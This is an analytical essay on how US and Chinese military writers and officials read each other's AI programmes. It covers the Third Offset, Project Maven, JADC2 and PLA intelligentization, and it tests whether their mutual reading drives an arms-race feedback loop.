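# How the Chinese and US militaries read each other's AI programmes: intelligentization, the Third Offset, Project Maven and JADC2

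## The American programmes, Chinese intelligentization and the claim that links them

The United States and China are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) into their weapons, their intelligence work and the way their commanders give orders, and each studies what the other is doing. Since 2014 writers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, have cited three American efforts as signs of an AI revolution in war: the Third Offset Strategy, Project Maven and Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2). American officials in turn cite the PLA's programme, called "intelligentization" in English, when they argue for moving faster. Some analysts conclude from this that each country's programme drives the other's.

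The four names refer to different kinds of things. The Third Offset was an investment drive, Maven is mostly software, and JADC2 is a plan for a network. Intelligentization is both a theory of where war is heading and a policy for getting there.

### The Third Offset Strategy

In American defence planning, an "offset" means making up for a rival's larger forces with better technology. The first, in the 1950s, relied on nuclear weapons to counter Soviet superiority in conventional forces. The second, from the 1970s, relied on stealth aircraft, precision-guided weapons and battle networks, the linked sensors and communications that direct these weapons to their targets.

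Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the Third Offset, formally called the Defense Innovation Initiative, at a forum in California on 15 November 2014. Breaking Defense (2014) described its purpose as maintaining American military supremacy for another 20 years against Russian and Chinese challenges. Hagel likened its potential to that of the earlier offsets and, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, expected its effect on the Pentagon's budget to grow as it matured. The technologies he named were robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturization, big data and advanced manufacturing, including 3D printing.

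Artificial intelligence is not on that list by name. It became central under Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense. FitzGerald and Brimley (2014) wrote in *Press Note* that his confirmation earlier in 2014 marked the start of work on the initiative. By late 2015 Work was presenting the teaming of humans and machines as the future of defence technology. Elsa Kania, an analyst of Chinese military technology, called this a "centaur model" in The Strategy Bridge's *数字化* ("Digitalization"), meaning that people and software make decisions together. The Third Offset never had a single contract or product. In a speech that Small Wars Journal printed, Work suggested that the plural "offset strategies" might be more accurate.

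### From Project Maven to the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 because it had more drone video than its analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan carried more cameras than there were trained analysts, and that some footage went unreviewed. Maven's engineers were to train computer-vision models to detect, label and track objects in the footage, so that analysts could focus on the parts that mattered. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, has been the main contractor since.

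The Maven Smart System grew out of that work, and it now covers far more than video. CSIS and the Pentagon's own demonstrations give a fairly clear picture of how an operator gets from sensor data to a strike:

1. The software gathers data from many sources onto one map: drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals, the positions of friendly troops, supplies. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, was drawing on 179 sources in 2024.
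2. Computer-vision models search the imagery and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Human analysts check the labels.
3. An operator selects a detection and, with a few clicks, moves it into a targeting workflow.
4. A recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike it, comparing time to strike, distance and fuel.
5. The operator chooses an option, can order the strike from the same screen, and afterwards watches the result through the surveillance feeds.

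The Maven Smart System puts the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the damage, on one interface. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that this used to take eight or nine separate systems. In US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using the system matched the performance of one that had employed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003. Stanley credits the system with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in the 2026 war with Iran, and the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

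A former senior defence official, speaking anonymously in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), said that AI was not running the war and that viewers of Stanley's demonstration had been wrong to conclude that it was.

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the system a "program of record", a formally approved programme with its own line in the defence budget. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) quotes his memo at length, and Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) confirms the order. According to DefenseScoop (2026), Pentagon spending on the budget line that pays for joint command software was to rise from about $240 million in fiscal 2026 to more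 than $2 billion in fiscal 2027, an increase officials attributed to the move "from rapidly deployed product to program of record".

Feinberg's deadline was the end of September. Eight days before it, Harper was still describing the change as something Feinberg had directed, which confirms the order but leaves it unclear whether the change was completed on time. Expansion went ahead regardless. Vincent (2026) reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that from 1 October the Marine Corps told its units at every level to give authorized personnel their own accounts.

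### JADC2

JADC2 is the plan that Maven increasingly serves. The Pentagon has pursued it since 2019 and later added "Combined" to the name (CJADC2) to bring in allies. It is meant to connect the sensors, weapons and decision-makers of all the services, on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. If an Air Force drone finds a missile launcher and a Navy ship is best placed to hit it, the ship should receive the target's location directly, without anyone copying coordinates from one service's system into another's.

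The Pentagon's AI office describes CJADC2 as "not a single system" but a series of interconnected capabilities, and much of it does not exist yet. CSIS notes that in April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide the effort and no way to track progress towards concrete goals. Partly in response, Feinberg's memo made AI-enabled decision-making the "cornerstone" of the strategy and asked for a plan that might put Maven under a single CJADC2 office. Foreign readers of American documents about JADC2 are therefore reading about an ambition at least as much as a working network.

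### Intelligentization

The PLA describes its modernization as a sequence of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. Mechanization (机械化) gave the PLA engines and armour, so that infantry who once marched now ride in vehicles alongside tanks. Informatization (信息化) builds forces and operations around information technology and networks. For example, a ship can fire at a target that an aircraft's radar has found. Intelligentization (智能化) comes next, and makes AI central to weapons, command and the conduct of war. An example that PLA writers often discuss would be a swarm of drones that coordinates its own attack, with no pilot steering each one.

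Informatization entered official doctrine in the early 2000s. USCC's *Getting to Where the PLA Needs to Be* traces its adoption to what the PLA saw of Western operations in the Balkans and Afghanistan, and dates its appearance in a defence white paper to 2004. The line between informatization and intelligentization is less clear. Major General Wang Kebin, then head of the PLA's informatization department, wrote in 2015 of a single "information revolution" that runs from digitalization through networks to intelligentization. In *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Michael Dahm, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, found the same view in several later authors, who saw intelligentized war as highly evolved informatized war. But he found that some had begun to treat it as a separate stage.

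PLA officers were using the word "intelligentization" before Xi Jinping made it policy. Xi's October 2017 report to the Communist Party's 19th National Congress called on the armed forces to speed up the development of military intelligentization.

The official English version of the July 2019 defence white paper, the State Council Information Office's *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019), describes "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon. Dahm translates the Chinese more cautiously, as "indications" that intelligentized warfare is emerging within informatized warfare, which is itself still evolving. Even so, the white paper went further than the 2015 edition, where "intelligent" was one of several adjectives for new weapons, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the “New Era”*.

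In October 2020 the party's Central Committee adopted a formula calling for the integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. The PLA was to pursue all three together rather than finish one before starting the next.

The latest step came on 30 July 2026, when Xi led a study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, on military modernization. According to Xinhua's English-language *Xi Focus* (2026), he called for more military use of unmanned intelligent technologies and for work on the "network information system", in order to "gradually establish an intelligent military system". Xinhua's Chinese report uses 智能化 ("intelligentized") where the English has "intelligent". Xi had asked for speed in 2017, so "gradually" may suggest a slower pace, but one adverb in a news summary is weak evidence of a change.

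The PLA has published no official definition of intelligentized warfare. CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* noted in 2021 that the PLA had adopted neither a definition nor a formal plan. The definitions in circulation come from individual scholars and the state press. One, from a Xinhua article translated in the Jamestown Foundation's *A Smarter Battlefield?*, puts AI at the core of operations, followed by a list of slogans that includes "brain-machine fusion" and "unmanned struggle for mastery". Because the term is so loose, Chinese writers can apply it to almost any technology they favour, and foreign readers can find in it more or less what they expected.

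Two features do recur: an interest in attacking an opponent's networks and an insistence on human command. In Dahm's account, American discussions of military AI tend to be about finding and destroying forces, whereas PLA strategists mostly want to paralyse the information systems that connect those forces. On human command, Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles in *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper. Articles that dealt with AI rose from 967 in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025, and those that explicitly gave a human commander the final say over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 to 153. These are keyword counts from a newspaper that prints nothing without authorization, so they track the official line rather than officers' private views.

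### Four meanings of "mirroring"

The claim that the two militaries "mirror" each other can mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence.

Dahm reports that PLA writers cite the Third Offset as a measure of how far behind China is. This is some evidence of what worries them, but not of what China then builds.

Emulation means copying a rival's ideas, organization or technology. Dahm suspects that one PLA concept, for highly mobile autonomous forces that strike at long range across several domains, borrows from the US Army's Multi-Domain Operations. Often, though, the evidence shows close study but not copying. For example, Kania, in The Strategy Bridge, describes PLA thinkers analysing Deep Green, an American research project on software to predict how a commander's options would play out.

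A counter is built to defeat a rival's system and may look nothing like it. The Pentagon describes a PLA concept, Multi-Domain Precision Warfare (MDPW), for finding weak points in an enemy's networked forces and striking them from several domains. This would be a counter to a military that is linking all its forces together.

Mirror-imaging is the mistake of assuming that a rival thinks and plans as one's own side does. If Dahm is right about the PLA's priorities, an American analyst who assumes that the PLA must want AI mainly for faster strikes, because that is what Maven provides, is mirror-imaging. Chinese analysts can make the same mistake about the United States.

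### The feedback claim

The claim that links the programmes is that each side's reading of the other's AI efforts drives its own efforts, which the other side then reads in turn. It resembles what scholars of international relations call a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Spelled out, it has five premises:

1. Chinese military writers take the American programmes as proof of an AI revolution in war.
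2. That reading shapes PLA policy.
3. American officials take intelligentization as proof of a Chinese threat.
4. That reading shapes American programmes.
5. Each side's response becomes new evidence for the other.

The list separates what people write from what governments do, because an officer in Beijing can cite Maven in an article while the PLA buys drones for reasons it settled on years earlier. Similarly, a Pentagon official can cite China to Congress to support a project the Pentagon already wanted. The claim could also be partly true. If premises 1 and 2 held but premises 3 and 4 did not, American programmes would influence Chinese ones but not the reverse, so there would be no loop.

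## What Chinese military writers say the American programmes show

Chinese military writers have published enough about the American programmes to test the first premise of the feedback claim, that these writers take the programmes as proof of an AI revolution in war. In the first years after Hagel's speech, many of them doubted that the Third Offset was sincere.

### A trap, a hoax or a real strategy

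Fan Gaoyue, a retired senior colonel and former chief specialist at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, wrote in *A Chinese Perspective on the US Third Offset Strategy* (2017) that hundreds of papers on the strategy had appeared in China since 2014. Some authors saw it as a trap to draw China and Russia into a military competition that favoured the United States. Others saw it as a hoax to cover American weakness. The rest saw it as a real competitive strategy, meant to strengthen the American lead in technology and protect the United States and its allies. Fan did not say how many papers took each view, so his account does not show which was most common.

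Writers who thought the strategy was a hoax did not treat it as proof of a revolution. Those who saw it as a trap are harder to classify, because they may well have believed in the technology and objected only to competing on American terms.

Fan thought the strategy grew out of American anxiety about relative economic decline, a changing world order, a more confident China and a resurgent Russia. He believed Washington was responding by moving the competition into fields where it had long-term advantages. He listed space, undersea warfare, air strike, missile defence and new weapons such as lasers and electromagnetic guns. "Smart weapons" and automated unmanned systems come near the end of his list, and the term "artificial intelligence" does not appear in the brief. He expected the strategy to speed up a "revolution in military affairs", but AI was a small part of it.

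Fan also doubted that the Third Offset would work as well as the earlier offsets, because the American share of world output had fallen, Congress had capped defence spending, and China and Russia had studied what happened to the Soviet Union. He forecast that China would follow a policy of "I do my things in my way", using asymmetric methods to develop the technologies it needed most, rather than respond tit for tat. Yet he expected China to invest in aerospace, cyberspace, unmanned systems and undersea warfare, which overlap heavily with the fields he listed for the United States. He was writing in English for a University of California series that had US Army research funding, and may have wanted to reassure his readers.

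*Chinese Perceptions of the “Third Offset Strategy”* (Wood, 2016) surveys articles that are similarly mixed. Wang Peng and Shao Dan, who taught at PLA air force and command colleges, saw the strategy as an expansion of existing American policy towards China. They thought it would be very expensive and that the American lead would be hard to keep because technology spreads easily. Ye Jianjun, a professor at a PLA academy of international relations, called it "Cold War thinking".

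Three researchers at a state aerospace company said its core was precision-guided weapons, which depend on electronic warfare. They argued that Russian jamming of Ukrainian GPS had pushed the United States to make its systems more "intelligent" (智能化). They saw AI as a remedy for jamming, which is a much smaller claim than saying it revolutionizes war. Wood called his survey an initial overview and wanted a closer look at more authoritative texts.

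### AI moves to the centre

The broadest evidence on Chinese views of military AI comes from a Lancaster University study, *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, which covers 140 Chinese articles from 1988 to 2022. These are all the articles in CNKI, China's largest academic database, with both 智能 ("intelligent") and 军事 ("military") in the title. Most of the writers worked for military institutes, universities or companies. The researchers read all 140 articles, more than 800,000 characters in total, and also used software to count words.

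Ninety of the articles, or 64 per cent, mention the United States. Its name is among the 20 most frequent words in the sample and occurs more often than those of all other countries combined, including Russia, Japan, Britain and Israel. Chinese military writers were looking to America before the Third Offset. In the earliest article, from 1988, Qian Xiaojiang described American software for supporting military decisions and urged China to "have some sense of urgency". Few others took up the subject until 2015.

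Wang Li, who worked at the state-owned defence company China Electronics Technology Group, made the most direct case for premise 1. In a 2017 article, Wang wrote that the leading military powers, above all the United States, expected the next arms race to be about intelligent technology and had released the Third Offset to widen their lead. Wang argued that China "urgently needs to catch up" or it would face a "huge generation gap". Chinese writers use "generational gap" (时代差) to mean falling a whole era of military technology behind a rival.

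Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA National Defence University argued in 2016 that this gap might be worse than earlier ones. A military behind in mechanization can buy newer equipment. One behind in informatization can still catch up, but only gradually, because networks need time and scale. Hu thought a country that fell behind in intelligentization might never catch up, "because war may not give you time to catch up". He did not explain why AI in particular would produce such a short war. But if he was right, waiting to see whether the American programmes worked would be very risky.

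In 2022, Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned against building military theory on a vague understanding of AI and a great deal of imagination. They argued that adopting AI hastily could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" and set back the PLA's modernization. Such caution is rare in the sample, where most authors call for urgent action.

The title rule helps explain that imbalance, since people who think AI matters little to armies seldom write about military AI. The rule also excludes a lot of relevant work. An article with "intelligentized war" (智能化战争) in its title would not qualify unless the title also contained "military" (军事). Ye's article on the Third Offset has neither required word in its title, so a study of how Chinese writers see American military AI leaves it out.

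The word counts show how often an author mentions the United States, but not whether the author admires it, fears it or lists it as one example among several. One long article can also contain as many mentions as ten short ones. Counting the articles that mention the United States, of which there are 90, avoids this problem of length. The other 50 articles on military AI do not mention it.

### AlphaGo

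The timing of the surge in articles is hard to interpret, because Chinese officers were watching AlphaGo as well as the Third Offset. AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind laboratory, plays Go, a board game that originated in China. It beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and Ke Jie, China's best player, in May 2017. *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania 2017) reported that the first match led the PLA to hold high-level seminars on what the result meant for war. Kania observed that the PLA, which usually learns from other countries' wars, was this time learning from a game.

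PLA strategists thought AlphaGo showed that a machine could handle the kind of complex analysis that command requires. Some imagined a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for humans to follow.

The most cited and most downloaded article in the Lancaster sample is about AlphaGo, and Hu wrote it with two others. In the article with his warning about catching up, he said that AlphaGo and the American Deep Green project had given Chinese researchers "a lot of inspiration". The White House published two reports on AI policy later in 2016, and China's national AI plan followed in July 2017, giving Chinese academics a domestic reason to write about the subject. Annual totals cannot separate the effects of these events from that of the Third Offset. Some of these writers saw AlphaGo, the work of a civilian laboratory, as proof of a revolution, and the Pentagon's plans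 mattered to them because they showed that the Americans had reached the same conclusion.

### How much authority the texts carry

Chinese military writing ranges from journal articles by engineers to speeches by Xi, which are very different kinds of evidence. CSBA called the work of PLA theorists on intelligentization "not authoritative". Newspapers carry more authority. *PLA Daily* is the organ of the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the PLA. According to Solen (2020), in *Chinese Views of All-Domain Operations*, some of its articles ostensibly give only their authors' opinions, but none contradict the commission.

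| Kind of text | Who stands behind it | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Party documents, white papers, Xi's speeches | The leadership | Official policy, usually in general terms |
| A line that *PLA Daily* repeats for years | The Central Military Commission | The institution's public position |
| A single signed article in *PLA Daily* | Its authors, with the newspaper's approval | A view the PLA permits, though it may not have adopted it |
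| PLA television | Scriptwriters, and guests who are often retired officers | The scripted parts reflect a considered view, but the PLA can disown what guests say |
| Academic and technical journals | The authors and their institutions | What specialists are studying and arguing about |
| Retired officers writing abroad | The author alone | One informed opinion |

The newspaper's omissions are harder to interpret. Lim points out that a missing subject is not proof that the PLA has overlooked it.

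### Doubts about all-domain operations

Solen, writing for the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, examined how the PLA's own media covered joint all-domain operations, the way of fighting that JADC2 would make possible. He used seven articles published between 2017 and 2020 in *PLA Daily* and its sister paper for militia members and defence officials, and an episode of a PLA television programme. The newspaper writers described the American concept accurately as it developed, and none disputed its logic.

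Most of them doubted that the United States could carry it out, and several pointed to rivalry between the services. One, Mu Xiaoming, accused the US Army of promoting an early version of the concept to win funding and a place in future wars. The television programme focused on the difficulty of combining systems from different contractors, and on whether allies in Europe and Asia would agree to host the new units.

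In May 2020 Li Mengyuan and Zheng Dazhuang, of the Academy of Military Sciences, wrote that the Americans had a "considerably long road to travel". They expected trouble with bandwidth and with telling true information from false during battle. The Government Accountability Office's criticism of JADC2 in 2025 suggests that their doubts had some basis.

One group from the same academy was more impressed. It cited unnamed analysts who were astonished at how quickly the concept had developed and thought it would in time "present a challenge" to China's security.

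None of the authors proposed a way to counter the American concept. The subject may have been too sensitive for a newspaper, but Solen thought it just as likely that the PLA saw little threat in a plan it did not expect to work. He also noted that the Americans had not yet settled on a doctrine for the PLA to counter.

The PLA's own "all-domain" goal is older than the American one. On 31 December 2015 Xi told the PLA's ground force to speed up its change from regional defence to "all-domain operations". The first American paper on what was then called Multi-Domain Battle did not come out until October 2016. Xi also seems to have used "domain" in a different sense. In Chinese military usage it can mean a geographical area, and he was contrasting the new model with an army that had defended fixed regions. Solen concluded that "all-domain" may at first have meant roughly "global".

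The meanings later converged. From 2017, PLA authors wrote about using strength in one domain, such as space or cyberspace, to make up for weakness in another. They also wrote about computer networks and AI that would let scattered units cooperate without waiting for orders. Two of them, Wu Zhonghe and Zhu Xiaoning, analysed the American concept in November 2017 and published their own account of all-domain operations five months later. This makes it plausible that they borrowed from the American concept, but Solen did not trace where their ideas came from.

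These writers took the American concept seriously as theory but did not treat it as proof that war had already changed. AI was only one of the technologies that interested them.

### From kill chains to Maven

Chinese writing has since become more technical. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), written for the RAND Corporation, reviews more than 100 journal and news articles from January 2024 to July 2025. It covers how the PLA itself wants to use AI, so it bears only indirectly on how the PLA reads American programmes. Most of the research it reviews was about speeding up the kill chain, whereas the strategists in Dahm's 2020 study were more interested in paralysing networks. The emphasis may have shifted, or engineers writing in technical journals may have different concerns from strategists.

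Some of the Chinese writers' ideas resemble parts of the American programmes. Two officers of an air defence brigade proposed a system that issues a live list of targets, compares the weapons that could hit each one and assigns the strikes itself. Maven's software also matches weapons to targets, but an operator makes the choice. The resemblance does not show that the officers were copying Maven. Wang and colleagues found that the PLA's interests in AI do not differ markedly from those of other militaries.

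They also quote Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, who wrote in 2025 that intelligentization should help to create "a new generational gap" with the armed forces of developed countries. Fu seems to mean a lead for China to open up, whereas Wang Li described the gap as a danger to China. One sentence from one professor is weak evidence, though, that the PLA as a whole has grown more confident.

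When the review does mention the United States, it mostly presents it as a danger. Researchers at Fu's university warned that once "an individual hegemonic country" fielded autonomous weapons widely, it would find military intervention easier. When Google loosened its limits on military uses of its AI, one of the PLA's official social media accounts accused the United States of risking "opening Pandora's box".

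On 12 October 2026 *PLA Daily* published Zhang Xiaojun and Li Lin's *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* ("The US military uses the Maven system to drive its intelligent transformation"), available on China Military Online. Zhang and Li begin with Feinberg's memo of March 2026, which they interpret as turning Maven from an experimental tool into permanent infrastructure for American joint command. This is a fair reading, since Bloomberg Government reported that month that every American regional command was already using the system.

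They then give their own account of how it has performed in three conflicts:

- **Ukraine.** Citing foreign media, they write that the United States combined reconnaissance data at computing sites abroad and passed intelligence on Russian artillery, supply hubs and command posts to its allies. It also used the war to improve its algorithms.
- **Venezuela.** In the American operation code-named Absolute Resolve, they credit Maven with telling military targets from civilian ones in a crowded city. They also write that it "autonomously" coordinated special forces, aircraft and electronic jamming from a command platform at sea.
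- **Iran.** They write that Maven rapidly screened more than a thousand key targets and cut the kill chain to minutes. It then assessed the damage automatically and planned follow-up strikes.

Zhang and Li cite no source for their claims about Venezuela or Iran. They also claim more for Maven than the Pentagon's own demonstrations show when they use the word "autonomously", although elsewhere they describe it as serving the judgement of front-line commanders.

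The article fits premise 1 better than anything the PLA's newspapers printed about all-domain operations. Li and Zheng had been judging a plan in 2020, whereas Zhang and Li were writing about a system that they believed had proved itself in combat. Even so, they list four weaknesses:

- Jamming, city buildings, camouflage and decoys make its identification of targets much less accurate.
- Storing classified data in one place creates a security risk.
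- In intense fighting it may give commanders more information than they can absorb, and so slow their decisions.
- Allies' laws on data make intelligence-sharing across borders fragile.

The list would be useful to anyone planning to defeat Maven, but Zhang and Li do not propose doing so.

*PLA Daily* had carried a more general caution on 1 October, in an article titled 军规先于算法 ("Military rules come before algorithms"). It argued that a technological advantage does not automatically become fighting power, and that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war through organization, tactics and command as well as technology. On this view, the important news about Maven in 2026 would be Feinberg's decision to give it a permanent place in the American command system. Zhang and Li begin with that decision.

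## What US officials say intelligentization shows

American officials were worried about Chinese military technology before intelligentization became Chinese policy. Hagel presented the Third Offset as a response to Russian and Chinese challenges almost three years before Xi called for military intelligentization, so the policy cannot have prompted it. This matters for premise 3, that American officials take intelligentization as proof of a Chinese threat, because they already believed in the threat.

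### An offset strategy of China's own

Robert Work gave his account of that threat after he left the Pentagon. In 2019 he and Greg Grant argued, in a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that China had an offset strategy too. The Diplomat's *Is China Pulling Off Its Own 'Offset' Strategy?* summarizes their case. The 1991 Gulf War had shown Beijing how effective American military technology was, and the Taiwan crisis of 1996 had shown how tense relations were. China responded with a long-range plan for parity and then supremacy. Work and Grant recast the Third Offset as a way to disrupt that plan, which in their account had five parts:

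- Acquire Western technology through industrial espionage.
- Disrupt the networks of sensors and weapons on which American forces depend, an approach called "systems destruction warfare".
- Be able to destroy deployed American forces at the very start of a war.
- Reveal some capabilities to deter the United States and conceal others to defeat it.
- Use AI to multiply the strength of China's forces.

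China had added the fifth part only recently. The other four would have worried Work even if the PLA had never written about intelligentization.

If China reveals capabilities to deter, some of what American analysts find in open sources is there because Beijing wants them to see it.

The Diplomat questioned whether "offset" was the right word for what China was doing. China has also built stealth fighters and aircraft carriers, which look more like attempts to match American strengths than to get around them. Work was also explaining, five years later, a US strategy he had largely designed. He and Grant present the United States as responding to China, while Wang Li and other Chinese writers describe the reverse. But even in Work and Grant's account, Chinese planners were reacting to American success in the Gulf War.

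### Intelligentization in the Pentagon's reports

Congress requires the Pentagon to report every year on the Chinese military. In the preface to the 2022 report, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China*, officials wrote that the PLA's goal for 2027 was to speed up the "integrated development of mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization". They wrote that achieving this could make the PLA a more credible tool for the Communist Party to use against Taiwan.

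A later, more detailed passage on intelligentized warfare describes the PLA as "researching" AI for missile guidance, target identification and autonomous systems, and "exploring" new ways to fight, such as wearing an enemy down with intelligent swarms. The firmest forecast is that the PLA would field "some intelligentized capabilities" over the next decade. Officials were using intelligentization as evidence of what China wants, which is weaker than the "proof" in premise 3.

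The latest edition, the US Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), was published on 23 December 2025 under the Pentagon's new name. Officials repeat the 2027 goal and describe intelligentization as one of several "previously identified trends" behind a revision of China's military strategy. The chapter on PLA strategy no longer has the separate passage on intelligentized warfare that appeared in the 2022 edition. This does not show that officials have lost interest, because the Pentagon now concentrates on new developments and leaves out much of the background it used to repeat, as Erickson (2025) points out in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*. The executive summary still lists AI, with biotechnology and hypersonic missiles, among the military technologies that China is developing faster.

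In the 2022 preface, US officials stressed "the importance of meeting the pacing challenge" from the PLA. In the 2025 preface, they promised deterrence "through strength, not confrontation", and wrote that relations with China were stronger than they had been in many years. They did not ask for a particular American programme in either preface.

US Army intelligence staff describe intelligentization as a future stage for China's command and reconnaissance structure. SOFREP's *Army Identifies China's Emerging Precision Attack Strategy* quotes them as saying that the structure is moving from "informatized (current) to intelligentized (future)".

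### What people ask for when they cite it

Dahm (2024) testified on intelligentized warfare to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In that testimony, *China C4ISR and Counter-Intervention*, he said that such warfare was still rooted in the older contest to control information on the battlefield.

Dahm recommended a full comparison of the two sides' command and surveillance networks, more backup capacity in the American networks, and better camouflage and deception against Chinese sensors. He also wanted stronger links with allies, more money for intelligence analysis and more published assessments of the PLA, but he did not recommend more AI.

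In 2024 he told the commission that the PLA's approach "copies a well-established U.S. military playbook", which is to blind and deafen the enemy, then pick off the units that have lost contact. In 2020 he had contrasted the PLA's interest in paralysing networks with an American interest in destroying forces. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one compared what each side writes about AI, while the later one described how the United States has fought its wars. He also called a sentence in the Pentagon's 2023 China report "somewhat misleading" because, in his view, it described how the PLA uses information technology but left out how the PLA thinks information has changed war.

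In November 2026 two US House committees published more concrete evidence. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), on the news site ChinaTechNews, summarizes their report. Procurement records showed that the PLA was looking for servers that could run the Chinese AI models DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system. People with links to a military cyber intelligence unit had also visited the headquarters of the Chinese AI developer Zhipu several times.

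A purchase request is better evidence than a theorist's essay because it shows that someone intends to spend money. It does not show that the PLA received the servers or that the command system works. The committees' chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, asked Washington to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and critical infrastructure. Doing so would restrict Chinese AI in the United States but would not in itself speed up any American military programme.

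Ben Noon and Chris Bassler, writing for CSBA in 2021, came closest to the feedback claim. They could not tell whether China was on the verge of a military revolution or "merely stumbling along" behind American ideas, but they urged the US military to discuss intelligentization more publicly because understanding it "can galvanize constructive American military efforts and preparedness, regardless of China's actual progress".

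Bassler and Noon gave this advice because they thought the Pentagon had said too little about China's nuclear expansion and its island-building in the South China Sea, and had lost years it could have used to organize a response. Bassler had worked at the Pentagon, but neither he nor Noon was speaking for it. Their article is evidence that American analysts saw the political use of intelligentization, but it doesn't show that officials took the advice.

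### How MDPW became a response to JADC2

Multi-Domain Precision Warfare (MDPW) is an example of how a cautious official description can be retold as a story about an arms race. In its 2022 report, the US Department of Defense wrote that the PLA "began discussing" the concept in 2021. Without mentioning JADC2 in the passage, the department said the PLA would use big data and AI to "rapidly identify key vulnerabilities in the U.S. operational system" and then combine forces from several domains to strike them.

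On 28 November 2022, a senior defence official briefed journalists about the report on condition of anonymity. The US Air Force's *China Military Power Report Examines Changes in Beijing's Strategy* carries part of the official's remarks, and C4ISRNET, a trade publication on military networks, later printed a longer extract. The official described MDPW as a way to find weak points in "an adversary's operational system" and exploit them "to cause its collapse". JADC2 does not appear in this statement either.

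In the opening sentence of C4ISRNET's January 2023 story, reporter Colin Demarest wrote that US officials say the Chinese effort is "fueled by a need to counter" JADC2. No official he quotes says this, though one may have told him so in remarks he did not print. The inference is plausible because the Pentagon had named the American system as the target, and JADC2 is the American plan for connecting that system.

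But the PLA had a reason to attack American networks before JADC2 began in 2019, so its wish to do so does not show that it was reacting to that programme. The Pentagon's 2022 report links MDPW to systems destruction warfare, which it calls "not a new PLA approach", and Work and Grant had described the same idea as part of a Chinese plan with roots in the 1990s. JADC2 may still have influenced the form that MDPW took.

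The *South China Morning Post* covered the story a week later. Liu opened *US military urged to act faster on interlinked warfare system* by saying that the United States must speed up its system as China pursues a rival one, and attributed this to American defence officials quoted in American media. Demarest's story contains no such appeal. The closest it comes is a draft instruction from senators to concentrate on JADC2 in the Indo-Pacific and a remark by the Air Force's chief information officer that her service needed to "automate more", neither of which was a response to MDPW.

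Liu also wrote, citing the Pentagon, that the PLA "first tested" MDPW in 2021. Demarest had written "first teased", so Liu may have misread the word. The change made it seem that the PLA was already testing MDPW as a system, when it was still an idea under discussion.

The American website Warrior Maven instead presents MDPW as a copy in its headline, *China's New Multi-Domain Precision Warfare Operational Concept Completely Mirrors US Strategy*, and the article calls the two sides' concepts "analogous if not identical". Demarest and Warrior Maven could both be partly right, since the PLA might connect its forces much as the Americans do, but with the aim of breaking the American connections.

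In less than two months, reporters had put together a feedback loop in which the United States builds JADC2, China responds with MDPW, and the United States must go faster. In the passage this reporting began with, the Pentagon did not say that MDPW was a response to JADC2 or that the United States had to go faster because of it. In its 2025 report, the US Department of War describes MDPW as "an evolution of the PLA's operational thinking" about a possible war with the United States, and again does not mention JADC2 in the passage.

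### What the warnings tend to leave out

Chinese specialists are often less confident about the PLA's progress than American warnings suggest. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviews 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022. Of these, 59 discussed obstacles to developing or fielding the technology, including 36 by authors from the PLA, its academies or the defence industry.

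Many of these authors thought the PLA was behind the US military. Some of their worries apply to American forces too, such as keeping networks secure, maintaining communications in intense fighting and building AI that people can trust. Bresnick thought others mattered especially for the PLA: poor collection and management of military data, a need for better sensors, and weak standards and testing. In his view, these problems could make it harder for the PLA to use AI against an enemy's networks, as MDPW would require. Many of these authors also feared that unreliable AI could start or escalate a war, kill civilians or attack its own side.

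Chinese authors take a professional risk when they criticize the PLA openly, so Bresnick counted their recommendations as signs of existing shortcomings. This is reasonable but may overstate the shortcomings, because an engineer who recommends better sensors may think the current ones are adequate. Bresnick acknowledges that the authors may not have known about secret work. The articles also stop in 2022, before the release of the DeepSeek and Qwen models that interest the PLA now.

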